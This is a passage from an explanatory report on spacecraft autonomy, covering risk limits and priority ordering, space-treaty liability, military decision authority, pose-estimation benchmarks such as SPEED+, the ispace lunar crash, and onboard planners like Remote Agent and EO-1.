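Five interviews can show that such motives exist, but not how common they are. They also leave out passengers and the general public, and Smith and colleagues want to hear from more of the people who operate these systems. Some of the background evidence comes from outside spaceflight. Smith and colleagues cite work on self-driving cars for the claim that highly autonomous systems weaken people's awareness of what is going on. A study of aircraft automation is one of their sources for the related claim that people who monitor a system know less about its state than people who steer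 it by hand. A driver or pilot sits inside the vehicle and can take over without signal delay, so these findings may apply to an astronaut in a capsule but less readily to a controller on Earth.

### Whether acceptance should settle the balance of control

Smith and colleagues conclude that social and human considerations should take precedence even when human involvement is unnecessary or adds risk to the mission. One good reason is that engineering alone cannot determine what risk is acceptable. NASA's limit for a Moon landing mission is nine times as high as its limit for a trip to the space station, and engineers cannot calculate whether a landing is worth the extra risk. The FAA allows neighbouring launch staff ten times the individual risk it allows other people, presumably because they work in the industry. Somebody had to judge that both differences were fair. Another reason is that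 a system its users distrust may never fly, or its operators may override it at the wrong time.

People often accept a risk without understanding it. In *FAA's informed consent rules leave space tourists flying blind*, the law firm Procido LLP complains that operators need to describe hazards only at a "general system level", and that passengers learn too little about health effects that may appear months or years later. Experts misjudge risk too. One of the five interviewees thought that many people in the space community had a false sense of security about autonomy. Passengers at least receive a form to sign, but people under a re-entry path can't expect one.

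Acceptance can also lead to a worse design, as the abort option shows. Take a capsule with a loss-of-crew probability of 1 in 300 and suppose its designers add a manual abort button (the figures are invented). In one flight in 3,000 the button saves a crew that would have died, but in one flight in 1,000 someone presses it at a bad moment and kills a crew that would have lived. The new risk is

1/300 − 1/3,000 + 1/1,000 = 1/250.

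The button has raised the capsule's risk above a limit of 1 in 270. If the two effects were reversed, the button would have lowered the risk to 1 in 375. The button's effect on risk does not depend on whether the crew likes it.

People's acceptance should therefore help determine how much risk is tolerable and who may bear it. Trials should determine whether a person or a machine can better stay within that limit. People can still reasonably spend extra fuel or money to keep human control, or even accept a little more danger to themselves if they know about it. They have no right to put strangers in more danger for their own peace of mind. A public regulator has to set the limit for people who cannot be asked, and it owes them an explanation because they had no chance to refuse.

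### Turning values into commands

A common-sense priority order puts people first, then other operators' spacecraft, then one's own spacecraft, and the mission last. Software cannot apply this order literally, because nearly every action carries some tiny risk to people, and a machine that always minimised that risk first would never consider the second item. Designers therefore need to set a risk limit for each item, below which the machine treats options as equally safe.

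The machine can then go through the list in order, discarding the options that exceed each item's limit. If every remaining option exceeds a limit, it keeps the one with the lowest risk for that item. It then picks the remaining option that preserves the most of the mission.

Suppose an old satellite will pass very close to someone else's. It has kept some fuel so that it can later come down over an empty ocean, but if it uses this fuel to dodge, it will eventually fall uncontrolled. The limit for each of the two risks is 1 in 10,000, and all the figures are invented.

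| Option | Expected casualties on the ground | Chance of hitting the other satellite | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 0.2 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | Continues, if it misses |
| Small dodge | 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | Ends a year early |
| Large dodge | 3 in 10,000 | 0.01 in 10,000 | Ends now |

The small dodge is the only option within both limits, so the satellite makes it and loses a year of work. The order of the first two items didn't affect this result, because the limits had already ruled out the other options. If the warning comes too late for a small dodge to work, the large dodge breaks the limit for people and holding course breaks the limit for other spacecraft. If people rank first, the satellite holds course and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrecking another operator's spacecraft. That operator may well object, and would have had good reason to ask for a say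 in the limits before launch.

The order becomes much harder to agree on when people are at risk both on board and on the ground. A winged spacecraft might return to Earth with damaged steering and four people on board. If it continues to its runway, which lies beyond a city, each of the four has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a casualty, and the expected number of casualties on the ground is 0.02. If it ditches in the sea, the chance for each person on board rises to 20 per cent, but nobody else is in danger.

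Two defensible ways of ranking priorities lead to opposite decisions here. If the uninvolved public comes first, the craft should ditch in the sea, because the four people on board agreed to take risks and the people in the city did not. If every life counts equally, it should head for the runway, where expected casualties are 4 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.1, compared with 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 in the sea.

US launch and re-entry rules lean towards the first. An operator that relies on aborting flights has to set flight safety limits. One purpose of those limits is to keep the expected casualties from a vehicle that strays off course below 0.01 in areas the operator does not control, which is half the 0.02 in the example. Under the eCFR, the flight safety system "must abort flight" once valid data indicate that the vehicle has crossed a limit. FAA definitions allow the system to break up the vehicle or to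 cut its engines so that it can land or abort safely. Under the rules, operators are to avoid an abort that would endanger the public more than continued flight would, but that comparison leaves out the people on board.

A human safety officer with a destruct switch would face the same choice. If a computer makes the choice instead, its designers have to answer the moral question months earlier, in writing, where others can object.

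### Responsibility under the space treaties

International law holds states primarily responsible when a delegated decision goes wrong. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. It also requires the appropriate state to authorise private activities and keep them under "continuing supervision". Article VII makes a state liable for damage that a space object causes to other states or their people if the state launched the object, procured the launch, or provided the territory or facility for it.

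The Liability Convention of 1972 makes that liability depend on where the damage happens. For damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, the launching state is absolutely liable, so the victim's state does not have to show that anyone was careless. For damage to another state's spacecraft in orbit, the launching state pays only if the damage was due to its fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible. If a satellite's software misjudges a burn and a fragment lands on a foreign house, the launching state therefore owes compensation, but if the satellite hits a foreign spacecraft, the owner's government first has to prove fault. The Convention does not define fault, and it does not cover damage to the launching state's own nationals.

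Tricco, Almenar and colleagues, in *The protection of AI-based space systems from a data-driven governance perspective*, ask what fault can mean once AI replaces a human decision. The state of the developer who trained the algorithm might be at fault, or the AI system might receive legal personality. They don't settle the question because their paper is about data. Legal personality would do little for the victim, because a satellite's software has no money to pay damages.

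The Convention refers to the fault of states and persons, which suggests a simpler approach of examining the human decisions around the machine. These include writing its mandate, judging the tests sufficient, and leaving the function switched on after any warning signs. Carelessness in any of these decisions could amount to fault even if no person chose the fatal manoeuvre. But if everyone took reasonable care and the machine still erred, the victim would probably receive nothing.

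That creates a bad incentive, because carelessness is harder to prove when it is harder to reconstruct why a controller acted. States could correct this by treating inadequate record-keeping as itself careless.

Article VI does not define "continuing supervision" either. A strict reading would require someone to watch the craft constantly, which would rule out any private probe that passed behind a planet. Under a very loose reading, a one-off launch licence would be enough, making the word "continuing" meaningless. A workable reading between the two would have the state supervise the delegation instead of every command. The state would approve the mandate, demand records, and keep the power to withdraw permission.

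The FAA's launch rules already contain some of the tools for this. Operators must name a person who gives final approval and a safety official who can examine the whole operation. They must also track which version of each safety-critical system flies, compare flight data with the assumptions in their safety analysis, and resolve any mismatch before the next flight. A satellite that operates for ten years has no next flight, so its regulator would need other occasions for review, such as a software update, the mandate's expiry date, or the first time the satellite does something its testers had not foreseen.

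### Faster delegation or a human final word

Many of the people who want faster delegation run large numbers of satellites or sell services to those who do. Halliwell (2026), an investor and former technology chief of the satellite operator SES, argues in *AI is ready to run spacecraft* that constellations are becoming too big for people to manage easily, and asks whether the industry will let AI help. He or his editors revised the article heavily within days, and it now adds that none of this replaces human oversight. Chiara Manfletti, who heads the space traffic firm Neuraspace, told an audience, "We want to take the human out of the loop," according to The Space Report's *Artificial intelligence shows vast potential for tackling old space problems*. Both have a commercial interest in the outcome, but there is a limit to how many satellites one operator can supervise.

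Scientists have a different reason to want more autonomy. Stahl (2025) writes in *Exploration on autopilot* that every active mission relied on human control in March 2025, and that exploration that needs quick, complicated decisions tends to stay out of reach as a result.

Owners are more hesitant. Analysys Mason's *Space industry players must develop a clear strategy* describes an industry that sees AI as "taking control" of costly equipment that nobody can easily repair. That worry is reasonable for a firm with one large satellite, but a firm with thousands can lose a few and learn from the losses, as long as the lost satellites don't collide with anything.

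*More than machines*, an essay in The Space Review, defends human decisions on grounds that would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes. It argues that exploration changes the people who do it, and that a report from an AI cannot pass on that experience. Controllers who once debated every image now increasingly monitor, and each success makes their withdrawal look more sensible. A machine built for efficiency may also overlook an unusual rock that a curious geologist would have picked up.

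The essay gives a strong reason to send people to Mars and let them decide what is worth looking for there. It gives hardly any reason to have them approve engine burns, and does not call for that. It leaves collision avoidance and fuel use to algorithms and reserves critical decisions for people. The essay therefore agrees with Manfletti about avoiding debris, but they disagree about which decisions are critical and how much danger is worth accepting to have humans present. The essay expects "devastating tragedy" along the way, which the crews would suffer.

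### Authority in military systems

The stakes are higher for military satellites because a manoeuvre that the operator considers defensive may look like an attack to someone else. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes a hypothetical US early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit with seconds to evade an approaching craft or deploy countermeasures. The essay argues that light delay makes human control impossible. This argument is weak, because a signal travels the 36,000 km from the ground in about 0.12 seconds, or about a quarter of a second for the round trip. The chain of command takes longer, but a government can shorten it. A better reason for autonomy is that an enemy can jam the link.

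The essay proposes an "authority architecture" that states which decisions a satellite may take in which circumstances, on what legal basis and under whose responsibility. According to the essay, the Space Force's main doctrine document of April 2025 leaves this out. The essay recommends that doctrine set thresholds and that hardware enforce them. It also recommends recording every decision a satellite takes while out of contact in a tamper-proof log that commanders can audit.

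A record of this kind would help a court or an inquiry, but it would not calm an adversary who has to decide within minutes how to respond. The scenario also treats evasion and countermeasures as if one delegation could cover both. Evading uses fuel and usually leaves time for explanations. Disabling another country's satellite is irreversible and could start a war, so permission to evade should not include permission to strike.

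*Decisions without deciders*, in The Space Review, examines decisions that look like mere configuration. In a crisis, software decides whose traffic slows down first, who receives satellite images, and which regions lose service. Many of these decisions are made on commercial systems, where an operator acting within its contractual rights could determine whether a military unit or a hospital stays connected. The article welcomes the speed, because no human could approve so many choices in time, but objects that nobody can establish afterwards why the system chose as it did.

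US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The essay argues that the directive does not cover these allocation decisions, and proposes that the Pentagon write the missing rules into its contracts. Systems would have to record what they observed and with what confidence, the options they considered and how each scored, and the model version in use. Priorities between users would be negotiated in peacetime, with compensation for companies that lose revenue when the government invokes them. A named official could override an allocation in an emergency and would be accountable for doing so.

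The timing matters because engineers are now writing the requirements for Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system with interceptors in space, which is due for a demonstration in 2028. Both essays accept that machines will take some of these decisions. They disagree with people who want a human in the loop for every use of force, which the first essay calls the preferred doctrine on land, at sea and in the air. That position remains feasible in orbit wherever the link holds and the commander can answer in time. Otherwise, a government can still forbid the machine to use force and accept that it may lose the satellite.

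## Checking that the machine sees correctly

A mandate might allow a spacecraft to approach another satellite but require it to stop 5 m away. The spacecraft can meet that requirement only if it can detect when it is 5 m away.

### What a spacecraft has to perceive

A lander has to determine its height, speed and position on a map, and locate boulders. A craft visiting another object has to determine the object's pose, which consists of three numbers for position and three for orientation. Satellites built for docking often carry markers and transmit their own measurements to help with this. An uncooperative target, such as a dead satellite, does neither and may be tumbling.

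The accuracy required depends on the task. Suppose a satellite's solar panel ends 2 m from its centre. If a visiting spacecraft's estimate of the satellite's orientation is off by 1.5 degrees, the tip of the panel is about 5 cm from its estimated position, which a gripper might tolerate. An error of 30 degrees shifts the tip by about a metre, and the spacecraft could fly into the panel.

Taking useful pictures in space is hard. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026) explains that no air scatters the sunlight, so shadows turn pitch black while metal in direct light overexposes the image. Light reflected from Earth softens the shadows only some of the time, and reflective foil adds glints that move as the target tumbles. Sunlight can also damage the camera, so *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental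 and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (Banker, Wozniak and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated spacecraft a rule that keeps the Sun out of the camera's view.

Two further difficulties affect learned software in particular. The first is that training a network takes thousands of images labelled with the correct pose, but satellites rarely meet at close range, so few real images exist. The second is that spacecraft computers are slow. In *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*, Park and D'Amico (2024) cite a pair of small satellites launched in 2022 whose navigation system updated only once every two seconds, and image processing often took longer than that.

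### What each sensor gets wrong

Designers often choose a single camera because it is small, cheap and uses little power. Lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, is much heavier and uses much more power. Church and Nikolian give a mass of 12.4 to 15.3 kg and a power draw of roughly 71 W for the lidar model that guided the commercial servicing craft MEV-1 to its docking.

| Sensor | What it measures | What it tends to get wrong |
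|---|---|---|
| Single camera | Visible light | Loses detail in shadow and glare; cannot tell a small, near object from a large, distant one unless it knows the object's size |
| Stereo cameras | Distance, from the shift between two views | Distance becomes unreliable once the target is far away compared with the gap between the cameras |
| Lidar | Distance, from the travel time of laser light | Shiny foil can deflect the beam, leaving a hole in the data or a false distance |
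| Radar | Distance and closing speed, from radio echoes | Usually too coarse to show how a small target is oriented |
| Thermal camera | Heat given off by the target | Parts at the same temperature blend together; foil reflects heat from elsewhere |
| Event camera | Changes in brightness at each pixel | Registers almost nothing if the scene is still; glints look like movement |

Combining sensors is most useful when they fail under different conditions. A second identical camera protects against a broken camera, but the same glare blinds both. ESA is developing instruments that add near-infrared or thermal images to visible ones. Casasco expects these instruments to relax the restrictions on when a craft may approach. ESA also plans work on event cameras, because ordinary cameras produce blurred images during fast manoeuvres and perform poorly in extreme contrast.

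### From a picture to a pose

From kilometres away, the target appears as a dot, and a camera can measure only its direction. Once the target's shape is visible, pose estimation can begin. Park and D'Amico describe the most common method, which has three stages and whose output usually goes to a filter.

First, the software finds the target and crops the image around it. The camera produces images of 1920 × 1200 pixels, but many networks accept only 224 × 224. Shrinking the whole image would erase the details of a distant satellite, so the software shrinks only the crop, which preserves most of them.

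Next, a neural network looks for keypoints, places on the target that engineers chose beforehand, such as corners and antennas. For each keypoint it produces a heatmap, a grid of values that peaks where the keypoint most likely is. A wider peak suggests a less certain estimate.

The software then works out which pose would put all the keypoints where the network found them, a calculation called Perspective-n-Point. It relies on the geometry of a camera. A point X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead appears at a distance

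u = fX/Z

from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. For the camera in question, f is about 2,990. Two corners that are 0.5 m apart and face the camera from 10 m away therefore appear 149 pixels apart. If the network places them one pixel too far apart, the target seems about 7 cm closer than it is. At 5 m, the same mistake costs less than 2 cm. The calculation also needs the target's true dimensions, since a half-size model at 5 m would produce the same picture as the real satellite at 10 m.

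Finally, a filter combines the new measurement with a prediction based on earlier ones and on the laws of motion. In the simplest version, a Kalman filter for one quantity,

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P/(P + R).

P is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the prediction, and R is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts a distance of 10.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the camera measures 10.4 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. K is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, and the new estimate is 10.08 m. The filter moves only a fifth of the way towards the measurement because the prediction was more certain.

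The filter can also use the same numbers to reject bad measurements. The difference between measurement and prediction has a standard deviation of √0.05, or about 0.22 m, so a measurement of 10.4 m is 1.8 standard deviations from the prediction, which is not unusual. A measurement of 12 m would be almost nine standard deviations away, and a typical filter would discard it.

A filter handles occasional errors well but repeated errors poorly. Many satellites look nearly the same from opposite sides, so a network may report a mirrored pose with a sharp, high-confidence peak for every keypoint. Lopo, Dehban and Ventura (2026), in *HAT*, measured this on synthetic images of the satellite PROBA-2. Below 7 m, 1.9 per cent of a pose network's first estimates were wrong by more than 90 degrees. At long range, which in this dataset meant distances up to only about 12 m, the share was 34.1 per cent.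 If the first estimate is wrong, software that tracks the target from frame to frame can follow the wrong pose indefinitely.

The proposed remedy keeps several candidate poses for each image and chooses the sequence that best fits the rotation seen between frames. On the same images, this step cut the average orientation error from 18.8 to 12.2 degrees. It cannot help if the correct pose is missing from the candidates. With a second pose network, the full method reduced the average pose error on three datasets and increased it on a fourth.

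### Measuring the domain gap

Engineers train pose networks on computer-generated pictures because real ones are scarce. The networks then do worse on real pictures, a loss called the domain gap. Park, Märtens and colleagues (2021) built the *SPEED+* dataset to measure this gap, using the satellite Tango from the Swedish-led PRISMA mission as the target.

SPEED+ contains 59,960 synthetic images, of which about 48,000 are for training and the rest for validation. To make the test images, the team photographed a half-scale model of Tango in a dark room at Stanford University, where one robot arm held the model and another moved the camera. Motion-tracking equipment supplied the correct pose for each picture. Ten diffuse light panels imitated sunlight reflected from Earth for 6,740 "lightbox" images, and a powerful lamp imitated direct sunlight for 2,791 "sunlamp" images.

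The team tested three existing networks trained only on synthetic images. The best, HigherHRNet, had an average orientation error of 1.51 degrees on synthetic images, 34.71 on lightbox images and 47.75 on sunlamp images. The worst averaged 92.95 degrees on sunlamp images, compared with about 126 for random guessing.

The laboratory pictures did contain the information a network needs. Another of the three networks was off by 44.5 degrees on lightbox images after training on synthetic images, but by only about 6 degrees after training on other lightbox images. The larger error arose mainly because the network had learned features of the computer graphics that real pictures lack.

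ESA and Stanford then ran a competition from October 2021 to March 2022, according to ESA's *Pose Estimation 2021* (2021). *Satellite Pose Estimation Competition 2021* reports that 36 teams submitted results. The teams received the correct poses for the synthetic images but not for the laboratory images. The organisers scored each category by adding the orientation error in radians to the position error as a fraction of the distance. The table gives only the orientation errors, in degrees, for the winners and later work.

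| Method | Used laboratory images in training? | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| HigherHRNet, 2021 baseline | No | 34.71 | 47.75 |
| TangoUnchained, lightbox winner | Yes, without poses | 3.19 | 4.30 |
| lava1302, sunlamp winner | Yes, without poses | 6.66 | 2.73 |
| EagerNet, 2023 | No | 1.75 | 2.66 |
| Park and D'Amico, largest version, 2024 | No | 2.03 | 3.40 |
| Church and Nikolian, 2026 | No | 1.17 | 1.56 |

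The winners could adapt their networks to the test images, but a real servicing craft has no close-up pictures of its target until it arrives. Park and colleagues knowingly allowed this adaptation to attract more participants. EagerNet's result from training on synthetic images alone is therefore more relevant to spaceflight than the winning scores, even though it came after the deadline.

Distorting the training images helped close the gap. Networks tend to recognise surface texture more readily than shape, and real foil differs in texture from rendered foil. Park and D'Amico repainted training images at random in the styles of different paintings to make texture an unreliable clue. They also tested the network on 25 pictures of Tango that PRISMA took in orbit. When the training included only ordinary distortions, such as noise and blur, the network was off by an average of 36 degrees on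 these pictures. Adding random styles to the training reduced the average error to 2.4 degrees.

Twenty-five pictures are too few to show that a network is reliable. Even if a network made no serious error on 25 independent pictures, its true failure rate could be as high as 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### The newest results and their limits

Church and Nikolian obtained their result, apparently the best so far on SPEED+, by adapting a general-purpose vision network with 840 million parameters. Accuracy was still improving with network size at that point. Keypoints also remain important, since networks that output a pose directly still err by about 12 degrees or more on the laboratory images, according to the comparison in *Precision-Aware Illumination-Disentangled Vision Transformer for Spacecraft 6D Pose Estimation* (2026).

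Even with an average error of 1.17 degrees, a few estimates could be dangerously wrong. The best configuration was off by more than 30 degrees on about seven lightbox images (0.10 per cent) and six sunlamp images (0.21 per cent). Example images on which smaller networks failed were nearly black or full of glare. One of those networks once placed the target at least 500 m from its true position, although no target in the dataset is more than about 10 m away. A simple check on plausible distance would catch that error, but it would miss a mirrored pose at the right distance.

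The test conditions were also favourable. Like Park and D'Amico, Church and Nikolian cropped their images using the target's correct location, so neither pair's scores include errors in finding it. Church and Nikolian also used the test images to choose some settings. This probably mattered little, because a simpler configuration still achieved 1.22 and 1.52 degrees when they chose settings on half of the images and scored the other half.

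The dataset shows only one satellite, at distances of up to 10 m, and the physical model's materials differ from those of the real Tango. Park and colleagues also removed sunlamp images with glare so strong that a person could not even roughly judge the pose. This made the benchmark fairer to the networks, but a camera in orbit will sometimes take such pictures.

Computing power is less of an obstacle than it was. On a small commercial processor from a family that has flown in orbit, one pass of the large network takes 0.13 seconds and the board draws 32 W. The best configuration needs twelve passes per image because it runs three networks on four rotations of the image. Based on the reported timings, that would take about 1.5 seconds at 32 W and 4.9 seconds at 10.8 W, so the low-power version would be too slow for a navigation system that updates every two seconds. The tests did not cover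 the processor's performance under radiation.

ESA finished developing its own pose network in 2025. Casasco reports an angular error below 1.5 degrees, a position error below a metre and more than 99 per cent valid solutions "in standard scenarios". His slide defines neither "standard" nor "valid". The project aimed to handle changing light and moving backgrounds, so "standard" may include some difficult cases. Anyone relying on these figures would need to know whether they cover saturated glare, a target with a broken or missing panel, and tumbling faster than expected.

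They should also ask how the remaining 1 per cent is distributed. At one image every two seconds, a 200-second approach produces 100 images, so on average one would have no valid solution. A filter can easily bridge one missing measurement. But glare usually lasts for many frames, and if all the failures from a hundred approaches occurred during a single approach, that craft would have no measurements at all.

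Park and D'Amico have also proposed that the network keep learning in flight, using the filter's estimates as the correct answers. That could adapt it to the real target's appearance. But the filter must first settle on the right pose, or the network would learn the filter's mistake. The network in flight would also no longer be the one tested before launch.

### A correct reading that software rejected

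In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon. The lander crashed because its software stopped using the altimeter, which was working. ispace published this explanation the following month.

On its way to the landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground drops by about 3 km. The measured altitude rose sharply, as it should have. But it now differed from the software's estimated altitude by more than the designers had allowed for, so the software classified the altimeter as faulty. From then on it rejected the altimeter's readings and used its own estimate.

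The lander's altitude estimate reached zero when it was still about 5 km up. The lander continued to descend at less than 1 m/s, as it would just before touchdown, until it ran out of fuel. In lunar gravity, a fall from 5 km takes about 80 seconds and ends at roughly 127 m/s.

The software's rule was meant to protect the lander from a broken altimeter, and it works like the Kalman filter's test for outliers. Suppose the filter's predicted altitude has a standard deviation of 100 m, and the filter discards any reading more than three standard deviations from the prediction (these figures are invented). A 3 km cliff puts the true reading 30 standard deviations away, so the filter rejects it. A standard deviation of 100 m would have been reasonable over flat ground. ispace had changed the landing site after the main design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately include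 the terrain along the new route.

A better rule would have considered the altimeter's later readings. Beyond the cliff, they would have continued to agree with one another and with the lander's speed, which is unlikely if an altimeter is broken. Lopo and colleagues' pose tracker uses this idea. If an image-based estimate differs greatly from the track, the software gives it much less weight but does not discard it. If four estimates in a row disagree with the track but agree with each other, the software realigns the track to them. This rule can also fail, because a mirrored pose may appear four times in a row, and someone trying to deceive a sensor would make the false readings consistent.

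### Matching the ground to a map

NASA's Perseverance rover used terrain-relative navigation to check its position as it landed on Mars in February 2021. The spacecraft carried a map of Jezero crater made from orbital images. As it descended under its parachute, a camera photographed the ground, and a computer searched the map for matching patches.

It first matched a few large patches to remove most of its position error, and then many small ones to refine the result. The designers required it to reduce an error of up to about 3 km to 40 m within ten seconds. The spacecraft then used a second map, on which the team had marked hazards, to pick the safest spot it could reach.

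This method is less vulnerable to a single misleading measurement. Dozens of landmarks have to point to the same position, so one false match stands out. An altimeter gives only one number to compare with the prediction. Perseverance's engineers had also given the system a map of the terrain, whereas ispace's software treated the sudden change in height at a real cliff as a sensor fault. A separate radar measured height and speed, so the spacecraft could have continued its descent if the camera had found no match, though it could not have chosen its landing spot well.

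Map matching needs an accurate map, enough light and a rough starting position. Casasco notes that ground controllers still have to supply that position, and may also need to cross-check the result by tracking the spacecraft. The map can also be wrong, especially for a small asteroid that nobody has yet seen up close.

### Tests before anyone relies on it

A single average is a poor basis for accepting a perception system. Testers should break down the results by lighting and distance, and count large errors separately from small ones. One small network that Church and Nikolian trained for comparison had an average error of 3.60 degrees on lightbox images. Without the 1.5 per cent of images on which it was off by more than 30 degrees, the average was 2.20 degrees. Someone who saw only the first average might think the network was always slightly inaccurate, when it was usually better than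 that and occasionally far off.

Each combination of lighting and distance needs enough images of its own. To show with 95 per cent confidence that serious errors happen less than once in 1,000 images, testers need about 3,000 independent images with no serious error. The whole sunlamp set has slightly fewer images than that, even before testers divide it by distance. If the system fails in one combination, its designers can write the limit into the mandate, for instance by forbidding an approach when the Sun is nearly behind the target.

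The software's stated uncertainty also needs testing. If the software gives a range that should contain the true distance 95 per cent of the time, testers can count how often it does. Ranges that are too narrow are dangerous because they make a filter reject good measurements, as happened above the crater rim.

Disagreement between sensors is useful if designers have decided how the craft should respond to it. If a camera and a lidar differ by a metre, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. A third sensor can help identify the faulty one, unless it shares a weakness with one of the others. Testers should deliberately introduce faults, such as a covered lens, a lidar that reads a metre too far, or a simulated cliff, and check that the craft detects the disagreement and keeps using the sensor that is right.

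The system also has to detect when a picture is unlike anything in its training. It can draw the target's outline at the estimated pose and compare it with the picture, or run several networks and check whether they disagree. Both methods can fail, because a mirrored pose can have almost the same outline, and networks trained on the same synthetic images may make the same mistake. Monitors for learned controllers face a similar problem. Testers can measure how often the image checks work by giving the system pictures with severe glare, a missing satellite panel or the wrong satellite.

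A warning is useful only if the craft has something safe to do next. For a short time it can continue on the filter's prediction. Suppose its estimate of its speed relative to the target has a standard deviation of 1 cm/s, and it has 1.5 m of room to spare. If its designers allow for three standard deviations, the position error could grow by 3 cm every second and reach 1.5 m in 50 seconds. Before then, the craft has to recover a trustworthy measurement or back away along a path its designers have already checked.

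A lander cannot back away for long, because hovering burns fuel. So it needs a second way to measure its height that doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first, and a rule for trusting a rejected sensor again once its readings make sense.

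## Letting the machine plan on rovers and science satellites

A rover needs a plan for what to do and when, even if it has its exact position and the location of every boulder. On most missions, people make that plan and send it as a list of timed commands. With onboard planning, the machine does part of this work itself.

### How an onboard planner builds a schedule

People give the planner goals, usually with priorities, and a model of the vehicle. The model lists the available actions, the time and energy each one takes, and the conditions it requires. The planner searches for a schedule that meets as many goals as possible without breaking a constraint. Another program, the executive, carries out the schedule and compares the results with the model's predictions. If they differ too much, the planner makes a new schedule starting from the current situation.

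Suppose a rover starts at 11:00 with 500 watt-hours (Wh) to spend above its protected reserve. All the figures are invented.

| Task | Duration | Energy | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to an outcrop | 2 h | 250 Wh | None |
| Photograph it | 20 min | 40 Wh | Before 15:00, for the light |
| Measure it with a laser | 1 h | 150 Wh | At the outcrop |
| Send the results to an orbiter | 15 min | 60 Wh | At 16:00, when the orbiter passes |

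The four tasks would use exactly the 500 Wh available. But the ground is softer than expected, and the rover arrives at 13:40 having spent 320 Wh. It has 180 Wh left for three tasks that need 250. Dropping only the photograph would reduce the need to 210 Wh, and dropping only the transmission would reduce it to 190, so the planner drops the laser measurement and keeps the other two. A rover following a fixed list of commands would have taken the photograph at 13:00, while it was still well short of the outcrop.

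Searching through possible schedules is the computationally hard part of planning. Four tasks can be done in 24 different orders, ten tasks in 3.6 million, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Constraints greatly reduce the search. With four tasks, if the drive must come first and the transmission last, only two of the 24 orders remain. Some planners start from a flawed schedule and repair one conflict at a time by moving, adding or deleting a task. This method is fast enough for a slow flight computer, but the resulting schedule may be acceptable rather than the best possible.

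### What the model leaves out

Better cameras would not have helped with the soft ground if the model did not include softness. Replanning may not help either, because the planner searches again with the same model.

Suppose a rover has 100 m to drive and can use 250 Wh without drawing on its reserve. Its model is based on 2 Wh per metre, but driving on the sand takes 3. Halfway there, the rover has 100 Wh left and needs 150 Wh either to finish the drive or to go back, so it can do neither without using its reserve. Because the model puts the energy needed at only 100 Wh, both options still look possible.

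The Spirit rover got stuck in 2009 when its wheels broke through a crust into loose sand, and it never drove again. An accurate map of the surface would have shown the crust. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes the general dilemma that engineers can certify rule-based autonomy, but it is brittle, while learned autonomy is more capable but hard to verify.

One remedy is for a rover to learn about the ground by driving on it. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) projected Perseverance's wheel tracks onto pictures the rover had taken before it drove there. A network then learned to connect the ground's appearance with the suspension's response, without anyone labelling the images. At a test site on Earth, a planner combined the network's scores with its usual map of the terrain's shape and steered a rover around boulders.

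The site was mostly flat, so it tested rock avoidance more than sand-trap avoidance. The training data, which come from Perseverance's tracks, also contain few examples of the ground a planner most needs to recognise, because the rover has driven only where people or its software classed the ground as passable and has never become permanently stuck.

### Who decided what

The table compares the authority of six systems, from the first planner in deep space to those on Mars in 2026.

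| System and first use | Left to the machine | Kept by people |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent on the probe Deep Space 1, 1999 | Order and timing of activities; response to simulated faults | The goals; ending the experiment |
| Autonomous Sciencecraft on the satellite Earth Observing-1, 2003 | Whether an image shows an event; which observation to replace | Possible targets, priorities and detection rules |
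| AutoNav on Perseverance, 2021 | The path around obstacles | Destination; limits such as maximum tilt |
| AEGIS on Perseverance, 2022 | Which rock to examine | The instrument and the kind of rock wanted |
| Generative AI route planner on Earth, 2025 | Nothing final; it proposed waypoints | Correction and approval |
| Mars Global Localization on Perseverance, 2026 | The rover's estimate of its own position | Destination and maps |

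People became willing to leave more routine work to autonomous systems for years at a time, but the authority given to those systems did not grow steadily. Remote Agent briefly ran much of a spacecraft, whereas the later AEGIS chooses which rocks to study.

### Remote Agent and the frozen executive

In May 1999 NASA let a software system called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1 as an experiment. Controllers sent goals, and the software planned the activities, including running the ion engine. A diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware to infer which part had failed. When engineers simulated a camera that would not switch off, the planner produced a new plan that allowed for the fault.

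On the second day the ion engine kept running after the plan called for a shutdown. Two parts of the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. One part had checked for an event that had not yet happened. The other part signalled the event before the first had started waiting for it, so the first missed the signal and then waited for something that had already happened.

The goals, the model and the search were sound. The bug appeared only if two steps happened in a particular order within a very short time, and months of ground tests had never produced that order. Before the flight, a model checker, a program that works through every possible order of steps, had found the same kind of bug in a related part of the software, but nobody had used it on the part that froze.

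Remote Agent was an experiment running on top of conventional flight software, so engineers could stop it and take over. They judged the deadlock unlikely to recur, left the bug in place, and ran a shorter test a few days later that completed the experiment's goals. A spacecraft with no other way to take commands would have had to break the deadlock by itself.

### Satellites that change their own schedule

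The Earth Observing-1 satellite applied autonomous planning to science. Its software analysed images on board for signs of heat, floodwater or changes in ice. In 2004 it detected the lava lake of Mount Erebus in Antarctica and scheduled another observation. The planner's model, the executive and the basic flight software each enforced the safety limits, so a bad plan had to get past separate checks before it could do damage. The system stayed in use until the mission ended in 2017.

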